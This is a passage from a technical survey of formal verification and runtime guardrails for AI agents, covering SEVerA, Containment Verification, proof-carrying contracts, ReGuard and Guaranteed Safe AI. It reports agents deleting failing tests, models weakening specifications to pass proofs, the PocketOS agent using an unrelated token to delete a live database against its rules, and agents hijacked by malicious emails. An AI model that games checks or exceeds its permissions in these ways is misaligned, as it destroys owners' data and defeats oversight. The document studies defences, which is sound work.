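| 4 | if x ≤ y then y else x | None | Nothing |

The stored examples let the generator discard some programs without calling the checker. The programs x + x and y + y, for example, are as short as x + y, but both fail on the first counterexample. The checker proves the last program correct for all integers by treating its two branches separately. Three examples were enough here, although there are infinitely many inputs. But the loop does not always end. If the language had no "if", the generator would try longer and longer sums without ever finding a correct program.

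Seshia and colleagues classify this loop as formal inductive synthesis, which they define as using examples to synthesise programs that satisfy formal specifications. In machine-learning terms, this is training a model that must also satisfy a specification. A learner sends queries to an oracle, and an "oracle interface" defines the kinds of query and response allowed. In the backup example, the learner submits a program and the oracle returns a counterexample. A different oracle might return the correct output for a given input. Many oracles can only search for violations, and failing to find one does not prove that none exists. The result is correct by construction only if the oracle can also prove that there are no violations.

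### A short program in place of a neural network

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, combined two such oracles. A trained neural network showed what a good controller does, and a verifier determined whether a simpler program was safe. In their main example, the controller has to keep a pendulum balanced upright. Their tool searched for a linear rule that imitates the network in the states the rule itself visits, with a large penalty for reaching an unsafe state. It found

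push = −12.05η − 5.87ω

where η is the pendulum's angle and ω its angular velocity. If the pendulum leans to the right and is still moving right, the rule pushes it hard to the left.

The verifier then looks for a polynomial that acts as a barrier between the starting states and the unsafe ones. If it finds none, the tool tries again with a smaller region of starting states. The tool then takes a starting state outside the proved region as the counterexample for the next round and fits another rule. The finished program is a chain of "if" statements that picks a rule according to the region the system is in.

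A proof about this program doesn't cover the network, so Zhu and colleagues use the program as a shield. The network acts as long as the predicted next state stays inside the proved region, and otherwise the program acts. To test this, they took a network trained to keep the pendulum within 90 degrees of upright and tightened the limit to 30 degrees without retraining it. In 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps each, the network alone entered the unsafe region 41 times. With a shield synthesised for the new limit, it never did, and the shield overrode only 414 of the five million decisions.

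*Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024) also uses a counterexample-guided loop to build shields of this kind. The approach suits systems with known equations of motion, where a simple rule can take over at any moment. But no short formula can replace the language model in an agent that answers customers.

### Contracts on learned parts

Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, leave the language model inside the agent and restrict what it can pass on to the rest of the program. In their system, a planner, which is itself a language model, writes the agent as a program that can call other language models, small neural networks and ordinary tools. The designer supplies a hard constraint and a reward. The goal is to maximise the average reward on a set of training examples, subject to

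Φ(x) ⟹ Ψ(x, f(x)) for every input x

The two need separate treatment because a good score on examples can hide a violation. Banerjee and colleagues mention coding agents that delete failing tests instead of fixing the bug.

The learned parts are the obstacle to a proof, because a large language model is too complex to verify and each round of training would require a new proof anyway. SEVerA therefore puts every call to a learned model inside a wrapper with a contract, a precondition and postcondition for that one call. The wrapper works as follows:

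1. It asks the model for an output and checks this output against the contract.
2. If the output breaks the contract, the wrapper reports the failed conditions to the model and asks again, up to five attempts in total.
3. If every attempt fails, the wrapper runs a fallback, a short program without learned parts that the verifier has already proved to satisfy the contract.

Every output of the wrapper has either passed the check or come from the fallback, so it satisfies the contract whatever the model's weights are. The verifier can then rely on the contract when proving the rest of the program correct. The check must give a definite answer for any concrete output, so contracts can use only computable functions and cannot include statements about "all" or "some" values.

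Suppose a language model chooses which old backup the database agent deletes to free space. The contract could require the model to name either a backup other than the newest complete one or "none", with "none" as the fallback. The newest complete backup then survives the deletion, whatever the model answers. A weaker contract might require only that some copy exists right after the deletion. The model could then delete the last backup while the live copy exists, which is a forbidden pair. A contract covers only one call, so the designer still needs the backward search, or something like it, to know what the contract should rule out.

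An example from Banerjee and colleagues shows how a proof uses the contracts. The agent has to recover an unknown function from noisy data, and the designer knows that the function is at least x^0.8 for x between 0 and 1 and at least √x for larger x. The planner first proposed a·x + b, with neural networks choosing a and b and contracts keeping both between 0 and 1. The verifier rejected this program because the contracts allow a = b = 0. The planner then proposed a·x^d, with a between 1 and 1.5 and d between 0.5 and 0.8. Every choice in these ranges satisfies both bounds, so the program passed.

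Training began only then, and it settled on a = 1.11 and d = 0.503, which give a function very close to the true one, √(1.23x). If the network had output a = 1.7, the fallback would have returned 1.5, the nearest permitted value. Training can use ordinary optimisation methods because no setting of the weights can break the constraint. It rewards both success at the task and outputs that satisfy their contracts, so that the agent relies less on its fallbacks.

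Banerjee and colleagues prove that the constraint need not reduce the reward. The proof assumes that a compliant output always earns more than a violating one, and that somebody can write a fallback for the whole task. Under these assumptions, an agent that uses the model's answer when it complies, and the fallback otherwise, earns at least as much as the unconstrained model. The first assumption fails if the reward measures only customer satisfaction, because an agent may please a customer with a forbidden refund. The second can fail where no simple action is safe.

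### What Banerjee and colleagues measured

They tested SEVerA on four kinds of task. In the first, the agent adds annotations to programs in the language Dafny so that a verifier can prove them, and it must not change the programs themselves. In τ²-bench, it serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline and must follow the company's policies. In GSM-Symbolic, it turns school mathematics problems into well-formed formulas. The fourth task is recovering functions from data. The table covers the first three. Each entry gives the success rate, followed by the rate of violations:

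| Task | Language model alone | Earlier specialised method | SEVerA without constraints | SEVerA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny, HumanEvalDafny | 73.7%, 8.1% | 86.9%, 4.0% | 84.8%, 5.1% | 97.0%, 0% |
| Dafny, DafnyBench | 68.7%, 10.3% | 81.6%, 8.2% | 79.2%, 7.9% | 89.1%, 0% |
| τ²-bench, shop | 11.3%, 76.3% | 42.2%, 0% | 49.4%, 10.3% | 53.6%, 0% |
| τ²-bench, airline | 13.2%, 68.4% | 39.4%, 0% | 44.7%, 25.5% | 52.6%, 0% |
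| GSM-Symbolic | 38.3%, 10.6% | 44.7%, 2.1% | Not reported | 66.0%, 0% |

The zeros in the last column are expected from the proofs. The higher success rates are more surprising. Banerjee and colleagues attribute them to the planner's search, which has to find programs that solve the task because shortcuts cannot pass the verifier. For the Dafny tasks, the planner wrote one component to handle accidental changes to the program and another to handle failed proofs. When the model was not told which conditions it had broken, success on HumanEvalDafny fell from 97.0% to 88.8%, and the share of cases that ended in the fallback rose from 5.1% to 9.1%.

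In τ²-bench, a checker called Agent-C examines each proposed tool call, such as a refund or a changed booking, in light of the calls before it. All the τ²-bench agents in the table used Qwen3-8B, a small open model. SEVerA's agents broke none of the encoded policies, but they failed to resolve nearly half of the requests. The fallback supplied the final output in 15.6% of the shop cases and 21.6% of the airline cases, and on its own it would have resolved only about 5%. In the airline domain, SEVerA also beat an Agent-C agent running on the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5, by 52.6% to 47.3%. This is weak evidence, because at most 40 airline tasks remained for testing and the difference is about two tasks.

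Banerjee and colleagues did not train the planner's programs further for the Dafny tasks, because they could not access Claude Sonnet 4.5's weights, or for τ²-bench, because they found training too expensive. The evidence that training works after the proof therefore comes from the other two tasks, GSM-Symbolic and function recovery. On GSM-Symbolic, training raised accuracy from 53.2% to 66.0%. In function recovery, SEVerA found a verified program for 33 of 35 problems. At the lower noise level, two established methods, PySR and LLM-SR, produced functions that broke the known bounds on test data in 22 and 11 of the 35 problems respectively. Even where LLM-SR respected the bounds, its average error was about eight times SEVerA's.

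All these proofs rely on user-supplied claims about the library functions, and SEVerA does not verify those claims. In τ²-bench, the program that checks tool calls also defines what counts as a violation. If its author forgot a refund rule, an agent could break that rule in every conversation and the measured violation rate would still be zero.

### How well models write code with proofs

SEVerA depends on a language model that can write programs a verifier accepts. Tests of this ability mostly use Dafny, Lean, and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. *AlgoVeri* (2026) groups Dafny with Verus because in both the programmer adds hints and an automatic solver fills in the proof. In Lean, the programmer guides the proof with a sequence of commands, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks the result.

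The hardest hints to find are often loop invariants, conditions that every pass through a loop preserves. For example, a program that reverses the digits of 123 moves them one at a time from one variable to another, through the pairs (123, 0), (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321). A useful invariant is that finishing the reversal from the current pair always gives 321. Proving that the program works for all numbers requires finding such an invariant, while testing it on a few numbers does not.

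In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked models to write both the code and the proof. Models usually had five attempts and could revise their answers after seeing the verifier's errors. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. These figures compare the languages only roughly, since about 4,000 of the Lean tasks had no counterpart in the other two. Adding a description in plain English made no significant difference. The best success rate on the easier task of proving existing Dafny programs correct rose from 68% to 96% within a year.

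*VeriContest* (2026) tests each step separately on competitive-programming problems in Rust. GPT-5.5, the best of the ten models tested, wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems and a correct specification for 57.2%. Given the specification and the code, it wrote an accepted proof for only 13.8%. When it had to write all three from the problem description alone, it succeeded on 6.8%.

Five months later, proof was no longer the obstacle. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, translated all 1,007 problems in the benchmark's repository into 1,325 Lean theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved every theorem in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 each. For the digit-reversal program, it found the invariant and finished the proof in about two minutes. Much cheaper models did nearly as well. GPT-6 Luna proved 1,146 of the theorems in a second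 run, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at its lowest effort setting proved all 50 of the theorems that took Opus the longest.

The two results are not directly comparable, because GPT-5.5 had one attempt at each Verus proof, while Opus could run Lean without limit and submit up to 40 versions. Opus's first version was still enough for 71% of the theorems. Serbanuta and colleagues also work for the company that makes the translation tool. But the tool cannot explain all of the improvement, because when they used the benchmark's own Verus procedure on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, Opus 5.5 failed on only one.

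These programs are short, and somebody else had already written both the code and the specification. *P³* (2026) addresses part of this gap by having a model plan the program and its proof together, so it can choose an implementation that is easy to prove correct. Its tests include tasks derived from real software libraries as well as textbook algorithms. The specification remains the harder problem, because no proof can show that it matches what people want.

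### When the specification is too weak

In Dafny and Verus, the keyword *ensures* introduces a postcondition. Every program that terminates satisfies "ensures true", even one that always returns the wrong answer. A model that writes its own specification can therefore obtain a valid proof by making the specification trivial. Bursuc and colleagues had to guard against this when they used models to translate specifications between languages. In a random sample, they also found a handful of specifications with trivial solutions, some because conditions were lost in translation and others because the people who wrote them had omitted part of the specification.

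A specification can also be too weak without being obviously empty. Suppose a model drops the first condition from the backup specification and keeps only f ≥ x and f ≥ y. If the days are never negative, the program x + y now passes. For backups made on days 3 and 5, it returns 8. An agent that deletes every backup not made on the returned day would then delete both, even though it has a machine-checked proof that its program meets the specification.

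*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how much such problems matter by auditing verified Lean code for 161 tasks. The coding agent Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, produced results that passed every formal check for up to 90.1% of the tasks, but only 34.8% were acceptable after an audit of the specifications. The models may not be responsible for the whole gap. The audit separately counts tasks with sound reference specifications, which suggests that some references were faulty too.

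Researchers use several checks, which catch different mistakes:

| Check | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test the specification on correct and deliberately wrong outputs | Conditions that are missing or too strict | Errors that no test case reveals |
| Compare it with a trusted reference | Changes of meaning | Errors in the reference |
| Have a model or a person review it | Omissions that are visible in the text | Whatever the reviewer overlooks |
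| Forbid changes to the specification and the code during the proof | Weakening them to make the proof succeed | Errors that were there from the start |
| Search the proof for unproved assumptions | Proofs with steps missing | Errors in the specification |

The first check would expose the weakened backup specification. For days 3 and 5, a good specification accepts the output 5 and rejects 8, but the weakened one accepts both. VeriContest supplies such wrong outputs for most of its problems, and Serbanuta and colleagues used them to validate 658 of their 1,007 translated specifications. The tests were inconclusive for the other 349. An agent reviewed 169 individually, and two more were checked against the benchmark's own specification, but only a sample of 40 was reviewed from the remaining 178. No review found a weakened specification, but apparently neither a test nor an individual review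 validated the other 138.

Their rules for the proofs are stricter. The theorem must stay byte-for-byte identical to the generated version, and the proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms. The second rule excludes *sorry*, Lean's placeholder for an unfinished proof. SEVerA applies a similar check to its Dafny agents, comparing the program's structure before and after the agent adds annotations. Without this check, the plain language model appeared to verify 76.8% of the HumanEvalDafny programs, but only 73.7% were both verified and unchanged. *DafnyCert* (2026) goes further and aims to certify that the Dafny specification itself is strong enough.

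The owner of the database can avoid part of the problem by writing the one-line specification by hand, so that a model supplies only the program and the proof. But the specification depends on a definition of "copy". If the model defines it as any file with the right name, an empty file with that name satisfies the specification. The owner should write that definition too, and test it on an empty file, a damaged one and a backup that stopped halfway.

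## Guarantees on the tool calls of language-model agents

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups with a single call to the cloud provider Railway, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The company, PocketOS, makes software for car rental businesses, and the agent was Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

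Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* summarises the account of Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It found an unrelated access token and used it to delete a storage volume in nine seconds. The latest backups were on the same volume, and the newest one Crane could recover was three months old. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the ones it had broken.

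Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway later restored the data, apparently in full, although its first replies had suggested that it couldn't. The safety rules did not prevent the deletion because they were only text in the model's input, which can make a bad action less likely but cannot block it. A guarantee requires a separate program between the agent and the cloud provider that checks each call.

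### Why guarantees attach to tool calls

Nobody has a usable formal model of how text affects its readers. Whether a paragraph misleads someone depends on what that person already believes, so no rule about words can define which text is misleading. But a language-model agent acts on the world through tools, and a tool call has a fixed form. It consists of a name and arguments, each with a declared type, such as a number or an identifier.

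The call that deleted the PocketOS data was *volumeDelete*, whose only argument is the volume's identifier. According to its documentation, as quoted by a Railway employee in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), the call "will permanently delete the volume and all its data". A designer can represent this in a world model as a transition from a state with the volume to a state without it. Likewise, a payment has an amount and a recipient, an email has an address and attachments, and a publication has a file and a destination. The world model only has to cover what these calls do, not the reasoning that led the agent to make them.

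Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, propose recording an agent's run as a log of events and writing specifications about the log. Their examples include the following rules:

- An agent may not delete a resource unless it has owned that resource earlier in the session.
- A confirmation token must come from an earlier request for confirmation, and nobody may use it twice.
- Every irreversible action must follow from an authorised plan.

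The log has to be defined as carefully as the rules. Suppose a rule forbids acquiring a file twice without a release in between, and an agent that has acquired a file hands it to a sub-agent. The run obeys the rule if the log records the first agent's release before the sub-agent starts, but breaks it if the log records that release after the sub-agent finishes. Barke and Murali also allow rules with conditions that only a learned model can judge, such as whether food is rotten, and these rules are only as reliable as the model.

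### Sorting tools by reversibility

Most tool calls need no strict rule, because somebody can undo them. A designer can sort them into three classes:

| Class | Example | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Edit a file under version control | Restore the previous version |
| Reversible at a cost | Book a room with a cancellation fee | Cancel and pay the fee |
| Reversible at a cost | Shut down a service | Restart it; customers have lost time |
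| Irreversible | Delete the only current copy of a database | None |
| Irreversible | Email a passport scan to a stranger | None, because the recipient keeps the file |
| Irreversible | Publish a secret | None, because other people may have copied it |

The agent can make reversible calls freely. For calls whose effects can be repaired at a cost, a budget is usually enough if it covers the repair as well as the action. Only irreversible calls need an absolute rule.

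A tool's name does not determine whether its action is reversible. Before the PocketOS incident, customers who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard could undo the deletion within 48 hours, but deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. The state of the system also matters, since deleting a volume is far less serious if a current copy exists elsewhere. The designer therefore has to classify each combination of state and action, or classify each tool by the worst state in which the agent might use it.

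A guarantee against irreversible harm should not rely on recovery that nobody has promised. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes another case, in which Alexey Grigorev was using the agent Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and destroys servers according to a description of the whole system. He uploaded a description that also covered a second website, and the agent issued a "destroy" command that wiped both sites, including 2.5 years of records and the snapshots he had counted on as backups. Amazon's support staff helped restore the data in about a day. This deletion and the earlier one both turned out to be reversible at a cost, but neither owner could have known this beforehand.

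### A rule for deletion

Suppose an agent may delete a volume v only if a verified backup exists and a person has approved the deletion. In temporal logic, the rule is

G(delete(v) → backup(v) ∧ approved(v))

The formula is short because the definitions do most of the work:

- backup(v) becomes true when a test restore from another volume produces exactly the data in v. It becomes false when v changes, or when the copy changes or disappears.
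- approved(v) becomes true when a person approves the deletion of v by name. It becomes false once the agent has used the approval.

A program that enforces the rule needs to remember only these two facts about each volume, so its automaton has four states per volume. It passes a deletion in one of them and blocks it in the other three. This is how it would handle a typical sequence:

| Event | backup(v) | approved(v) | Deletion allowed next? |
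|---|---|---|---|
| The agent copies v to another volume | False | False | No |
| A test restore matches v | True | False | No |
| The owner approves the deletion | True | True | Yes |
| A customer makes a booking, which changes v | False | True | No |
| The agent makes a new copy, and a test restore matches | True | True | Yes |
| The agent deletes v | False | False | No |

Both conditions were false at PocketOS. The latest backups were on the volume that the agent deleted, the three-month-old backup did not match the current data, and nobody had approved the deletion. If the rule had required only that some backup exist, the old one would have met the backup condition.

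The rule still misses the forbidden pair in the database example. If v is the backup, the live copy is on another volume and may match v exactly, in which case it counts as a backup of v. With the owner's approval, the agent could then delete the real backup and leave only a live copy that the next disk failure would destroy. The definition must therefore require that the remaining copy survive a disk failure.

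Two volumes can also be each other's backup, like the copies on the two servers in the example with several agents. To prevent simultaneous requests from destroying both, the enforcing program has to check and carry out one deletion before it checks the next.

### Proving that the framework enforces the rule

The program that checks the calls may contain mistakes. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) therefore proposes verifying the agent framework, the ordinary software that carries out the actions the model chooses.

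Their method covers boundary-enforceable properties, which they write as a condition

Π(s, a, e, s′)

on the state before a step, the action the AI requests, the event that the framework then causes, and the state afterwards. For the deletion rule, Π says that if e is the deletion of v, then backup(v) and approved(v) are true in s. If the framework rejects a request, e is an event with no effect. Limits on payments, file access and network connections also fit this form. Truthfulness does not, because it depends on what the AI's words mean.

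The proof represents the AI as a havoc oracle, a procedure without a body that may return any value the type of actions allows. The verifier must show that Π holds for every possible sequence of returned actions. The result therefore applies equally to a careful model, a model that a malicious web page has hijacked and a random number generator. It also applies to more capable models, because the proof covers every action they could choose.

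Moon and Varshney use two descriptions of the framework. The abstract one is a small state machine that expresses the policy, and the concrete one is a state machine much closer to the code. A refinement proof connects them by showing that:

1. their initial states correspond;
2. whenever their states correspond, each step of the concrete machine has a matching step of the abstract one, with the same action and a corresponding event, after which the states correspond again;
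3. if the abstract step satisfies the policy, so does the concrete step.

By induction, every concrete run mirrors an abstract run, so if all abstract runs are safe, all concrete runs are safe too.

For the deletion rule, the abstract machine could have a single flag for approved(v), while the concrete one keeps a list of approval tokens. The states correspond if the flag is true exactly when the list contains a token for v. If a programmer forgets to remove tokens after use, then after a deletion the flag is false but the token is still in the list. The states no longer correspond, so the second condition fails and the verifier rejects the proof.

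Moon and Varshney wrote such a proof in Dafny for PocketFlow, a very small agent framework in which an agent is a graph of nodes and each action determines the next node to run. They proved that, for any sequence of actions, the agent reads files only inside its workspace folder, calls only tools on an approved list, and stops within a fixed number of steps. Dafny then translated the verified program into Python. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the Python version recorded only permitted events.

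Language models wrote the specifications and proofs. To keep the model from restating what the code did, Moon and Varshney hid the code from it while it wrote the safety property. They also required that Dafny reject two damaged versions of each proof, one with most of its content removed and one with a deliberate modelling error. They ran this process four times on two example agents. Every run succeeded, using 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, and Dafny took at most 2.5 seconds to check each path through an agent.

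These checks missed one kind of error. The second agent's data did not fit the template for safety properties, so a model that could see the code left the relevant field empty. A property such as "every path in this list is inside the workspace" is trivially true if the list is always empty. The specification passed every check but did not constrain that part of the agent.

The theorem also assumes effect exclusivity, meaning that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified interface. The PocketOS agent bypassed the safer routes by sending a request directly to Railway with a token from the user's machine. If a framework offers a tool that runs arbitrary shell commands, that request and a harmless command are indistinguishable in a proof about the framework. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend narrow tools, with a sandbox underneath to block other routes.

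Sandboxes have bugs as well. Moon and Varshney mention a flaw in the Linux kernel that went unnoticed for nearly a decade and let programs gain privileges they should not have had. A more capable agent is more likely to find such a flaw. The theorem does not depend on the agent's capability, but its main assumption may become harder to maintain as capability grows. PocketFlow's interface has only four kinds of action, so it is unclear how well the method works for frameworks with dozens.

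### Checking calls while the agent runs

Many systems leave the framework unverified and check the agent's actions against a policy at run time. Moon and Varshney mention three from 2025. AgentSpec enforces rules written in a domain-specific language. VeriGuard verifies generated policy code. CaMeL runs the agent's program in an interpreter that controls where information may flow. Information flow matters when an action is acceptable but its arguments are not. For instance, an agent that is allowed to send emails should not take the recipient's address from a malicious web page.

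Such policies need not make an agent less useful. In Banerjee and colleagues' online-shop tests, the run-time checker Agent-C eliminated measured violations and more than tripled the success rate, probably because an agent that breaks the shop's policy usually also fails the customer's task. These agents used a small model that broke the policy most of the time, so the checker would improve the success rate less for a model that rarely breaks it.

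A policy blocks some acceptable calls when its rules are stricter than the requirement behind them. Suppose a trip must cost at most 2,000 euros and may involve four payments. A limit of 500 euros per payment keeps the total within budget, but it blocks a 900-euro hotel even if everything else is cheap. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), the agent avoids such limits by proving that each call respects the requirement itself. A program called the Airlock works out what the agent must prove, checks the proof, and makes the call only if the proof is correct.

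Their example is a contract between a family and a travel agency's agent. At every moment, spending must be at most 2,000 euros, every booked hotel must have a rating of at least 7 out of 10, and the family's passport may go only to the consulate. A language model that both parties have agreed on rates the hotels. In an illustrative session:

- The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so no proof exists and the Airlock rejects the call.
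- The agent requests a rating and receives 5. It asks again and receives the same recorded answer.
- It finds a hotel with a rating of 8 and books it for 900 euros.
- An email tells the agent to send the passport to an unknown address. The agent tries, and the Airlock rejects the call.
- The agent claims its 300-euro fee before the visa has arrived, and the Airlock rejects this too. After the visa is granted, the same claim succeeds.

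The Airlock does not have to detect the agency's conflict of interest or the malicious email. After the first booking, the agent could commit another 1,000 euros, because 900 + 1,000 is within the budget whatever the hotel replies, but it could not commit 1,200. The same method would protect the database. To delete the backup, the agent would have to prove that a copy survives even if the disk fails during the deletion, and no such proof exists because the claim is false.

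Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds for every agent, including a malicious one, and have formalised the proof in Lean. The guarantee depends on accurate descriptions of the tools, correct Airlock software and isolation that leaves the agent no other way to act. It also treats the hotel model's score as correct, so if misleading photographs fool the model into giving a bad hotel an 8, that score is still binding. Since nothing runs without a proof, the agent may be unable to take a safe action because it cannot find a proof in time.

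### Undoing and delaying actions

Designers can also change the tools so that fewer calls are irreversible. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions through the API (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the old call had also deleted the backups' records, so the backups looked unavailable. Railway now delays deleting backups too.

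In the world model, a delayed deletion leaves the volume pending deletion for 48 hours, during which anyone with access can cancel it. The delay therefore prevents permanent loss only if somebody notices in time. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday, so a 48-hour window would have closed on Sunday. Customers notice within minutes when a live database disappears, but an archive that nobody opens until Monday would already be gone. The owner could ask for a longer window or require that somebody review all pending deletions at least every two days.

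Delays can also cause problems. In the support thread *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a customer complains that a deleted volume still counts towards a storage limit and prevents a new deployment, and asks for a way to delete it immediately. If Railway offered immediate deletion and an agent could use it, the agent could again destroy the data in a single step.

Database programmers have long used transactions, groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. Railway's staged changes apply a similar idea to servers. An agent can queue changes such as adding a service, changing a setting and removing a database, but they take effect only when somebody deploys them, with a chance to review the list first. This protects against a bad plan only if the agent cannot approve its own changes. Grigorev now reviews every plan himself and no longer lets the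 agent run Terraform commands.

Railway also offers agents a connection with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. The fixed set limits which calls an agent can make, but the agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong volume. Abdelwahab's claim that with this connection "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" is therefore too strong.

No tool can recall a message after someone has read it. For emails, payments and publications, designers can only delay the effect, for example by holding messages in an outbox for an hour or placing money in escrow, as the travel contract does. These delays are ordinary engineering without a proof of their own, but a designer can include them in the world model, which makes some forbidden pairs permitted.

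### Guardrails that learn to predict failure

All these methods need someone to specify the relevant state and the effects of each tool. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues instead train a guardrail, ReGuard, on the outcomes of an agent's actions. ReGuard works with a latent representation, the list of numbers into which a language model converts its input text.

The designer supplies a margin ℓ(s), which measures how far the true state s is from failure and is negative once failure has occurred. For a shopping agent, the margin is the budget minus the total in the cart. The ideal guardrail would know the value

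V(z) = max_π min_t ℓ(s_t)

where z is the latent representation of the current situation. As in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, this is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the agent acts as safely as possible. A related function, Q(z, a), gives the value after a particular action a. If Q is positive, ReGuard passes the agent's action on. Otherwise it substitutes the action with the highest estimated value.

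In the e-commerce test, an agent must bring a shopping cart's total below $50 before checkout and has time to remove only five items. One cart contains seven items, costing $14.47, $16.99, $23.95, $34.00, $68.50, $101.99 and $209.99. An unprotected Llama model first removes the items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. Even if it uses its two remaining removals on the most expensive items, the cart will cost $50.99. The third removal was therefore a forbidden pair, although it made the cart cheaper and the failure appears only at checkout. ReGuard finishes with a cart worth $40.94.

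ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, compared with four or five for the Llama models. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without any special training. With only eight carts, these differences are weak evidence.

The driving test is larger. A simulated car travels at constant speed, and the guardrail has to steer it past obstacles using only a written description of the scene. Pandya and colleagues compared ReGuard with other guardrails and with models that received only instructions:

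| Method | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained guardrail with the car's exact position | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard, text only | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Guardrail trained on another model's judgements of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The comparison is weak evidence about current models, because GPT-5 and GPT-4o are no longer among the strongest and GPT-5 had little opportunity to reason. The results are better evidence that a small model can learn long-term consequences from text, since ReGuard is a modified version of Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model in the tests.

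Pandya and colleagues also let other models drive, with ReGuard intervening only when it predicted danger. They compared it with a version of the LlamaGuard classifier that they had retrained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. This version had the lowest failure rate because it stopped the simulation when it detected danger, but a real moving car can't be halted this way. It completed no more trips than the unprotected agents. Adding a policy that steered away from danger barely helped, because the classifier's warnings came too late for the car to avoid the obstacle. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three driving models, even though they had trained it only once.

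In a third test, the guardrail could only advise a simulated human driver. It received the correct steering action and had to persuade the driver to take it. The share of safe trips rose from 44.9% to 64.2% with an ordinary driver, and from 26.4% to 41.6% with one who listened only to urgent warnings.

ReGuard estimates its safe set with a neural network whose predictions no verifier has checked, whereas Moon and Varshney, and Ciliberto and colleagues, prove theorems that cover every action an agent could request. The guardrail correctly classified 99% of the actions from which it could still keep the car safe, but it also classified as safe 44% of those from which it could not.

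Training also requires a simulator that reports failures reliably, and Pandya and colleagues note that many kinds of agent lack one. For the database, a designer could build one from disposable copies and let an agent destroy them thousands of times. The guardrail might then learn to recognise risky situations that nobody had listed. For the deletion itself, the two-condition rule is simpler and stricter, so a learned guardrail makes more sense as an additional check than as a replacement.

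## What the guarantees cover and what they leave out

A rule that protects the last backup works only if the program enforcing it has the correct location for the backup. Every guarantee in the earlier sections states that a particular policy satisfies a particular specification in a particular world model. Proving this doesn't show that the world model matches the real environment, or that the specification describes what people want.

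### The parts of a guarantee

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, build a general framework on this form. They call a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with four things:

- a policy π;
- a world model m, which maps each state and action to a *set* of probability distributions over the next state and observation;
- a specification ψ, which gives each policy and world model a number between 0 and 1;
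- a verifier V, which computes or bounds that number.

The result V(π, m) must lie in a permitted range, for example above 0.99.

Because m returns a set, the same definition covers both readings of the database. The set contains every possible failure probability for the disk in the game, but only one, such as 0.001, in the MDP. Let ψ be the lowest probability, over everything in the set, that a copy always survives. For an agent that starts with both copies and never deletes the backup, ψ is 1 under both readings. For an agent that deletes the backup once and immediately makes a new one, ψ is about 0.998 in the MDP and 0 in the game.

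Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to express how much risk a society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. They also want the world model to include every effect that matters to the specification. This is hard to check because nobody can list the effects they have overlooked.

The framework grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
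|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, checked against human-made ones | Natural language that a black-box AI interprets | Standardised tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten, for limited properties | Randomly varied tests |
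| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify physical laws | Logic, with learned components for some concepts | Automated search for failures |
| 5 | None needed; the specification covers all possible worlds | Parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, using the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten, for comprehensive properties | Inference that would eventually cover every input |
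| 7 | | Everything people want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a bound on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | Sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues consider a verifier strong enough only if it is at level 8 or above. A formal proof at level 9 is sufficient even if it is too long for a person to read, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check it.

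The database specification is at level 3, and its verifier is at level 10, since a person can check all forty transitions. The world model is harder to place. Dalrymple and colleagues put handmade models at level 4 or 5, but nobody derived the database table from physics, so level 3 seems fairer, but only if a storage expert has audited the table.

A higher level is not always more useful. A specification that covers all possible worlds can constrain only what the agent outputs, not what happens afterwards. A guarantee that the agent never sends a delete command for a given volume can hold in every world, but a guarantee that the data survive cannot, because in some worlds a fire destroys them. Moon and Varshney's proof about the PocketFlow framework concerns only outputs, so it needs no model of the AI or of the outside world.

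### A correct proof about the wrong disk

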